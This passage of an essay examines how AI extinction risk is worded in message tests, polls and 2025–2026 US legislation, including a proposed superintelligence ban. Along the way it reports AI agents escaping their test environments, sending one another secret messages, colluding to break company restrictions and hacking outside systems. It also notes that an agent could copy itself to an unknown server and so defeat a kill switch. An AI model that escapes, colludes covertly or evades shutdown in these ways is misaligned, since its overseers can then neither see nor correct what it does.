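The survey had no question about how fast people expect AI to improve, so it can't test the second reason. The third reason fits better, since most people have a job or know a child. But the messages about jobs and children did best among people over 65, many of whom have retired, and childless respondents ranked the message about children second. Concern for other people may explain this better than concern for oneself. Vividness may also matter, as *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* found for stories about identifiable victims.

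A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe AI will kill everyone. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can sensibly care more about unemployment, no matter how a campaigner words the warning.

The study's main limit is that it varied the kind of harm, such as job loss or human extinction, as well as the wording. The three messages within each theme used different tactics, such as stressing the risk, appealing to a consensus or telling a story, but these mattered less than the theme. The result is good evidence that Americans in 2025 found unemployment a more compelling subject than extinction. It doesn't show whether a campaigner warning of an AI takeover should call it extinction, catastrophe or loss of control.

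A British trial found a similar order. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a technology entrepreneur, gives the results as index scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for human extinction. The index appears to compare the harms with one another, so the 14 is probably not the percentage of people who would act. Jobs might not have come first in the American study if it had included an environmental theme.

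Unlike the American survey, this trial also measured behavior, and more than a quarter of the participants signed an actual petition for AI regulation. Both studies compared different harms rather than different names for the same harm, and both predate the warnings of September 2026.

### Tests of the terms themselves

Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* (2024) came closer to testing single words. About 1,400 Americans said how much they liked a movement that promoted giving resources to various causes. For AI, half read about "ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation", and the others read about preventing threats from AI "which could threaten the extinction of humanity".

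The more controversial descriptions were generally less popular, but the gap varied widely by cause. It was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds. For pandemics there was no apparent gap, although only one description mentioned disasters that "could threaten the destruction of humanity". So mentioning the end of humanity does not always put people off. Rethink Priorities suggested that COVID-19 may have made such talk seem less alarmist. The two AI descriptions also differed in more than the word "extinction", since only the milder one mentioned regulation, which many people want.

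A second experiment in the same series, with about 2,100 Americans, included a much cleaner comparison. Some participants read a description of a field that tries to reduce risks from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology, and were randomly assigned to see it called either "existential risk reduction" or "global catastrophic risk reduction". Other participants saw only names. Of these, "global catastrophic risk reduction" was one of the better liked, and "existential security" did relatively poorly, largely because many people gave neutral answers to terms they may not have understood. People who read a description were more positive about nearly everything except longtermism, which suggests that a label matters most when people have no other information.

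In a third study, about 1,200 British adults read the names and descriptions of several ideas and rated how much they liked each one from 1 to 7. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95 and longtermism 4.75. These ratings are useful for naming a charity but provide little evidence of whether a warning would frighten people into acting.

"Loss of control" appeared in a small pilot by Noah Wilson, who gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts. One cited expert warnings, another explained how AI systems pursue goals, a third used an analogy for superintelligence, and the last was a story about a gradual loss of control. The story raised concern most, by an average of 1.88 points, compared with 1.24 for the text about goals. But with about 25 readers per text, chance could easily explain the differences between the four (*p* = 0.18), and twenty of the participants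 were Wilson's friends and relatives. The texts also made different arguments, so even a clear difference in their effects would not have shown that the phrase "loss of control" was responsible.

No published experiment appears to compare "extinction", "catastrophe" and "loss of control" while keeping the rest of the message the same. Such an experiment would not be hard to run, since three groups of 1,600 people could read the same paragraph about an AI system that escapes its developers, with only the final warning changed. Until someone does this, claims that one term works better with the public rest on comparisons between different harms, different terms or different polls.

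### What the polls asked

Polls can still show how many people accept a particular statement. The table lists the two polls from the beginning of this section with others. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* refers to the organization's earlier poll about the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. Gallup asked about safety rules in October 2025, and the polling center AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI development a year later.

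| Poll | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 59% agreed, 26% disagreed |
| Gallup, October 2025 | Whether they want rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% did |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Whether the risk of losing control of AI is serious and Congress should ensure it is addressed | 84% agreed, 7% disagreed |
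| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Whether companies should wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast or too slowly | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

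These numbers show broad unease, but some of them measure less than they seem to. The AP-NORC question is about speed, so a person who worries only about jobs or electricity bills can answer "too fast". People also tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads to them, especially reasonable ones that few would dispute, such as that companies shouldn't build something they can't control.

Responses also depend on the alternatives offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centers and allowing them with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban. Only 38 percent chose it when the alternative was data centers with safety rules. Across eight versions of a question on federal oversight of AI, support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. The finding of majority support is therefore solid, but advocates and opponents could accurately cite figures up to 19 points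 apart.

The phrase "losing control of AI" may also mean something different to voters than to researchers. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people placed AI within a wider story of losing control over their lives, and some complained about rich people who want to "make everything AI". A voter who agrees that we are losing control of AI may be thinking of an employer rather than a system that resists shutdown.

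Even the trend in concern about loss of control is uncertain. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that this concern fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, citing a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cite the same survey as evidence that it was holding steady at around 60 percent. The figures may come from different questions, which would be another reason not to compare polls with different wording.

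### Why concerned people may do nothing

Unlike the Quinnipiac question, the 2025 message test forced people to choose. The two can give different results because people can easily say they are concerned about many things at once. Suppose that 73 of 100 people worry about human survival, 80 about their jobs and all 100 about the price of food. A poll would correctly report that nearly three quarters are concerned about human survival, but if each person could give time to only one cause, possibly none would choose it.

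People also seem more likely to name AI as an extinction risk when a poll lists it. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Nine percent mentioned AI, against 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear and similar weapons. About 17 percent had chosen AI from a list in a YouGov poll the year before. Rethink Priorities suggested that people might not think of AI until they see it on a list, or might fear looking silly if they mention it. Either would keep them from raising the subject with a neighbor or a politician.

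In its research plan on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, Social Change Lab calls the distance between worry and action a "mobilization gap". It had earlier argued in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that movements need grievances, and above all anger. In its 2026 trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. It also helped if the harm was already happening and if it affected people the reader felt responsible for. A data center that raises a town's electricity bills can make people angry at a particular company, and they know which meeting to attend. It is much harder to be angry about an extinction that hasn't happened, or to know what to do about it.

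Campaigners sometimes illustrate this by comparing numbers of supporters. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition takes much less time than going to a march.

### Concern, action and votes in parliament

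The evidence suggests that the same words will not work equally well for making people worry, getting them to act, and persuading an official.

Warnings of extinction do seem able to raise concern. Existential headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI capable of such harm in the Hoes and Gilardi experiments, and 79 percent of Wilson's readers said they had become more worried after an average of three minutes. (Wilson asked them to report the change themselves, and some may have given the answer they thought he wanted.)

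A real incident may persuade people of AI's dangers better than warnings from famous people. In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. People who had dismissed catastrophe as conjecture now found it plausible, and many were horrified.

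The script was rewritten between two rounds of focus groups, not tested in a randomized experiment. The second script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have contributed to the result. Still, the result fits the simple explanation for the 2025 survey, that people discount extinction because they don't believe in it.

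Messages about harms that are close and already happening did better in the tests at moving people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about such harms will also reduce the larger risks. For instance, outrage over chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against a model that might help make a weapon. They admit that the outrage could just as easily lead to age limits on chatbots, which would not help against such a model.

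Unlike the public, officials can be met one at a time and taken through the argument for an hour. A three-person team from ControlAI, a campaign group, talked openly about catastrophic risk and persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Nobody knows how many would have signed after a milder pitch, but the case shows that a message that does badly with the public can still persuade legislators. Officials may not need to fear catastrophe to support such measures, since participants in the first round of the Engagious groups supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about it.

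### Do tested words mislead people?

Some advocates believe that AI will probably kill everyone, but messages about jobs and electricity bills do better in the tests. An obvious objection to using those messages is that they mislead people about what the advocates most fear. Someone who joins a campaign about data centers has not agreed to help stop superintelligence, and may feel used if they learn that this was the goal. They might also stop campaigning once the company agrees to pay for its own power station, which would not reduce the danger the organizers are worried about.

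*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* invites this objection by saying, "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." But its larger argument is more open than that sentence suggests, since a parent who starts by worrying about AI companions may come to see why nobody can make these systems completely safe, and then what that means for more powerful ones.

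Rethink Priorities answered the objection in a note to its own tests, in *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*. It wrote that advocates should not "disguise their true beliefs" to suit an audience, and that testing is meant to find wording that people can understand and that does not put them off needlessly. A broader term can also be honest. *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* quotes an organization that chose "global catastrophic risks" because the phrase includes existential risk and suits both donors who want to protect future generations and donors who want to protect people alive today.

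The reply is convincing about which examples an advocate chooses and in what order, but weaker when the advocate leaves out the main fear. The script that Engagious recommends starts with jobs and children but goes on to say that AI by itself could threaten humanity, so anyone who hears all of it learns of that fear. A group that collected signatures against a data center and then showed them to a senator as support for a ban on superintelligence would mislead both the signers and the senator.

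## Warnings of extinction return to American politics, 2025–2026

Some advocates warned of extinction and never tried leading with jobs or electricity bills. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky set up to work on superintelligent AI, said in its 2024 communications strategy that it wanted the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It planned to persuade politicians by telling them that misaligned AI smarter than people "will kill everyone, including their children". The word "will" makes this a much stronger claim than the 2023 extinction statement, which mentions only a risk.

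### The case for bluntness

MIRI had considered milder language but decided against it. It thought that plenty of other groups were already using such language to build coalitions, often with staff who privately agreed with MIRI, and that audiences could tell when someone was trying to manage their reactions. Its main reason, though, was how much it was asking for. Politicians usually compromise, and MIRI believed they would accept something as drastic as a worldwide shutdown only if they understood that the alternative was death. Yudkowsky had made the same argument in 2023 in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, where he wrote that so large a request succeeds only if policymakers realize that business as usual will kill their own kids too.

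This argument is partly right. Nobody would shut down an industry worldwide to prevent an incident that injures 51 people, so anyone who wants a shutdown has to explain that the danger is far greater. But a politician can disbelieve the explanation and trust the speaker less afterward. MIRI accepted that people might take it less seriously or stop inviting it for a while.

In June 2025 MIRI's president, Nate Soares, accused many of his colleagues in AI policy of cowardice. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, 2025) describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence could wipe out humanity in a process that might start within three years.

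Soares also blamed mild language for the fate of SB 1047, the California bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and to include stronger rules. One of them concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been weaker. Soares drew the opposite lesson, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance were talking about competition with China and rules that protect big companies, which suggested to him that they hadn't understood the subject was extinction. He also thought the bill looked suspicious because it asked for annual reports, which seemed too weak a request from people who expected everyone to die.

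Soares understates what the bill would have done, since it would also have prohibited some releases. And Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, but a franker warning would not have provided that evidence. Soares admits that he and the drafter each found support for what they already believed, so the episode can't settle the matter.

Soares's better evidence came from early readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Yudkowsky published that September. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Strangers with slight connections to the two men, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, were also more receptive than Soares had expected. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would yet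 do so in public. The endorsements impressed the SB 1047 drafter, who nevertheless pointed out that bluntness might not have worked in 2023 even though it worked in 2025.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that was less blunt about the danger but nearly as demanding. Its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Extinction comes last in a list of concerns that includes economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedoms and national security, so someone who fears for civil liberties but thinks extinction far-fetched could sign it. The prohibition could be lifted, unlike the permanent ban that Bernie Sanders proposed a year later.

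### A moratorium, a letter and an escape

Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, introduced the Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would halt construction of large AI data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its profits with workers and protect people from higher electricity bills. The sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), uses the phrase "existential risks" once, in a clause that would ban chip exports to countries without laws against such risks. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), doesn't contain the phrase but does refer to "the future of humanity".

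The bill quotes Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". The estimate is one of ten warnings in the bill's first list, six of which are about machines replacing workers. A second list includes the central demand of the October statement on superintelligence. The sponsors thus included extinction in a bill mostly about money and work, an approach broadly in line with the results of the message tests.

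Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" in the wider sense that Kamala Harris had given it in London. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, she listed surveillance, sexually explicit deepfakes and rising electric bills, then called for a framework to deal with "the existential harm AI poses to our society". The release also warned of a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet". Nine House members cosponsored her version, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The Associated Press thought neither chamber was likely to advance it, in a report WRTV carried as *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

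The strict sense had appeared in Congress a little earlier, with Republican support. The U.S. Senate text of the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have federal evaluators help Congress judge whether AI systems might "pose existential threats to humanity".

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,300 people eventually signed it, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides, a Democrat. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Someone can support that request without believing that AI will kill anybody, if they worry that AI that builds better AI might advance too fast for the people in charge of it to keep up. Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, responded with a bill to have federal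 scientists track AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

That month the public also learned that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had got onto the internet on their own. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the agents sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. One wrote, "We should obey collective". OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The escape is alarming even without these messages, which the sponsors of the later ban chose as the most alarming of a great many. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their systems had also hacked outside companies. In early August Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led a group of House Democrats who wanted a hearing with the companies' executives,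 according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence*.

Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, the day OpenAI released Astra. Sanders said it would also direct the government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Neither mentioned extinction in the announcement, but Sanders warned that companies were losing control of their technology, "with potentially cataclysmic results", and Casar said superintelligence could threaten "the security, freedom, and lives of Americans".

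### Three posts about what insiders believe

Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, used much plainer words five days later. He wrote on X on September 8 that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks, another current employee, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps in the next few years. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes all three.

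Hubinger also gave a number, putting the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). That is a longer period than Coxon's, which ends in about four years, so the two forecasts together don't support a 10 percent chance by 2030. Hubinger's estimate is also very different from MIRI's message, because someone who sees a 10 percent chance that everyone will die still expects that they won't, though most people would refuse to board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

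All three mainly described what people in the industry believed. This made the posts newsworthy, because outsiders had suspected for years that companies talked about extinction to make their products sound powerful, and an employee who gives up his equity has no obvious product to promote. But the posts added little evidence about the danger itself. AI researchers had been giving such estimates in surveys for years, and another sincere estimate doesn't show whether any of them is right.

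The posts were also much franker than Anthropic's own safety policy.

### How politicians answered

Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said Washington needed to "wake up". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. Some members privately disliked that idea because it might take work from committees they already sat on.

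Few of them repeated the warning in its original form. Sanders came closest, calling AI "an existential threat to humanity" when he introduced the ban on September 23. Yet on a call with reporters the same day, he compared the catastrophe he feared to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He may have wanted examples that people remember, but neither came close to ending humanity, and the comparison makes the danger sound much smaller than extinction.

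Cruz talked about "catastrophic risks", by which he meant biological and nuclear threats. His party's voters already regard these as matters of national security. Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the government's AI safety researchers, pointed to legislation on the subject. In January 2025 he had asked Elon Musk on his podcast how real the prospect of "killer robots annihilating humanity" was, in a conversation Soares thought rather dismissive.

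President Trump said on September 10 that he was not concerned about AI leading to human extinction. Twelve days later he told the UN General Assembly that he would rather say "superintelligence" than "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Sanders had picked the word to name something nobody should build, but Trump used it for the prize in a race with China, so campaigners can't rely on the term alone to frighten people.

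A senior Democrat on a House committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously, was the least impressed. "I think he's wrong," the lawmaker said of Coxon, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. But the lawmaker also thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported the select committee, partly because it would save their own staff from having to study the subject. MIRI would not see much success in winning a skeptic's support for a milder proposal, since it doubts that anything short of belief in the danger will produce strong enough laws.

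### What the ban would cover

Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence in two ways in their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A system would qualify if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It would also qualify if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

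The bill they introduced on September 23 narrows the first definition. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system must now *beat* human performance in most domains or tasks, rather than match it. The change is sensible because a good deal of existing software could arguably match an average person across a broad range of tasks. The second definition is now graver, covering the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The earlier summary may have left out the word "destruction", so its appearance here can't be safely credited to Coxon, who posted his warning between the two versions.

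The bill would ban a system that met either definition, even if it had not escaped anyone's control. In a post on X quoted by Axios, Sanders described superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control", but the bill would also ban a brilliant system that obeyed every order. It therefore covers an AI-enabled coup better than the usual definitions of loss of control do. If a general had an obedient AI capable of disempowering humanity, the bill would ban that system whether or not anyone died. The bill does less about gradual disempowerment, which need not come from any single system.

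It is hard to test whether a model could disempower humanity, because engineers can't let it try. They can test for narrower abilities, such as finding flaws in software or deceiving an overseer. The bill therefore also bans systems that show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, to hack into computers by bypassing restrictions, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. These resemble the capabilities that companies already test for under their safety frameworks.

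In November, Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that this part of the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. A single trait is enough to trigger the ban, which covers developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even inside a company. The sponsors say in their own press release that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen also cites METR, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. That may not count as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers any capacity to "automate" it, without that qualifier.

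This objection is hard to answer on the wording he quotes. Casar has correctly said that the bill would not pause all AI, since a simple weather-prediction program has none of these traits, but the most capable chatbots probably have several. The sponsors might reply that the bill is meant to cover such chatbots, because companies should remove dangerous abilities before selling their products. Their September summary does give the new federal agency the job of supervising such removals. But then "a ban on superintelligence" is a misleading name for a bill that would also prohibit much of today's most advanced AI.

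The bill has a separate pause for models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the September summary also included a "corporate death penalty". Schlangen points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Because the definitions are so broad, an engineer could have trouble telling whether a new model was prohibited.

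Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome on the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' concern about superintelligence, praised them for taking it seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

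### A switch and a duty of care

Supporting two other proposals required much less belief in extinction risk from AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted AI developers to build into their systems a "kill switch" that a person can activate. Moran wrote during the September alarm that "we need AI to flourish", a view compatible with wanting a switch.

A switch is useful only if someone knows when to press it and the system can't stop them. It would not have helped during the two weeks when OpenAI was unaware of the problem. It might also fail if an agent had copied itself to a server whose owner didn't know it was there. MIRI also asked for an "off-switch" in 2024, but it meant international controls on computing that would let governments halt any dangerous AI project, rather than a component of a single product.

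The Senate draft was potentially stronger, although its wording was milder than the ban's. The majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating it with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), relying on a Reuters report, writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the most advanced developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing about how much power the government should have.

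The draft would also override state AI laws. If the final definition covered only the biological and nuclear threats that Cruz mentioned, the draft could replace California's law, whose list includes models that evade control, with a federal rule that does not cover them. Or it could give Washington a power that no state has, to stop releases. The phrase "catastrophic risks" allows either outcome, depending on how it is defined and how strong the veto is.

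| Measure | How it names the danger | What it would do before anyone is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Threats to "the future of humanity", among many others | Stop construction of large AI data centers until new laws pass |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | AI that improves itself | Have federal scientists track the capability |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | "Destruction or disempowerment of humanity" | Ban superintelligence and systems with precursor traits, and pause advanced AI |
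| Lieu–Moran bill | A system that people may need to turn off | Require a switch |
| Senate draft | "Catastrophic risks" | Require preventive design and let the government block a release |

The table partly supports the claim that softer wording leads to softer policy. The ban has the gravest wording and the harshest rules, and the bill to monitor self-improvement has mild wording and mild rules. The Senate draft doesn't fit, because the power to block a model's release is a strong one, whatever the danger is called. SB 1047 didn't fit either, because it based a prohibition on "critical harm". MIRI could reply that the Senate text was only a draft, and that it expects such laws to be weakened into ineffective compromises. That did happen to California's bills, though blunt wording might not have protected them.

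### What the warnings achieved by December

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the measures in the table. House Republican leaders showed little urgency in September. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow data center bill, and the House had only four working days left before a six-week election recess. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. The ban was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on far weaker rules. The laws on catastrophic AI risk that governors had signed, in California, New York and Illinois, all predated Coxon's post and did not mention extinction.

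Members of Congress who had said little about AI felt they had to respond to the warnings, reporters asked the president about human extinction, and Sanders urged candidates to start talking about superintelligence before the elections (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). This was a large change from early 2023, when the White House press secretary laughed at a question about extinction.

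Their effect on what company leaders proposed is less clear. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposed a general pause. These are serious demands, but they concern speed and testing rather than a ban, and the word "pace" comes from the July letter. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Soares had thought politicians made that charge because nobody had told them the subject was extinction, but Sacks made it after Amodei's own employees had told them so in public.

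Plaintiffs also used AI leaders' frank statements against their companies. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers in November, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, and cited the leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. In September, chatbot subscribers had sued several companies, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Whatever the merits of these suits, they give company lawyers reasons to discourage executives from speaking plainly about extinction and from agreeing in public to do something about it.

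#### Incidents or words?

The dates suggest that the hacks did more than the posts to produce the ban. Casar was asking for hearings in early August, and he and Sanders cited the escaped agents at length when they announced the bill, five days before Coxon wrote anything. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published on the day of Coxon's post, already reported on bills in the United States and Britain and connected them with fears of AI escaping human control. The group ControlAI drafted the British bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Such bills from individual members very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes.

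The rush of statements after September 8 is easier to attribute to the posts, because many of the politicians were answering them directly. But the posts came from people in an industry whose products had just broken into other companies' computers. The models of 2026 were also far more capable than those of 2023, when the heads of three leading labs signed their warning of extinction. We therefore can't say how Congress would have received Coxon in a summer without such incidents. The Engagious focus groups suggest that the incidents helped, since a real escape persuaded conservatives whom famous executives had not.

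Nobody died when AI agents hacked Hugging Face, and a legislator who knew nothing else about AI might have responded with stricter rules on computer security. Justifying a ban on superintelligence also required an argument about where such escapes could lead, which groups like MIRI had been making for years. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, used both the incident and the argument in September. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot", a phrase that makes sense only to someone who already thinks the earlier incidents were warnings of something worse.

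Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In a November interview, Casar proposed a smaller version of his bill, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI), and said it might even win Republican support. The bill he introduced in September mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.
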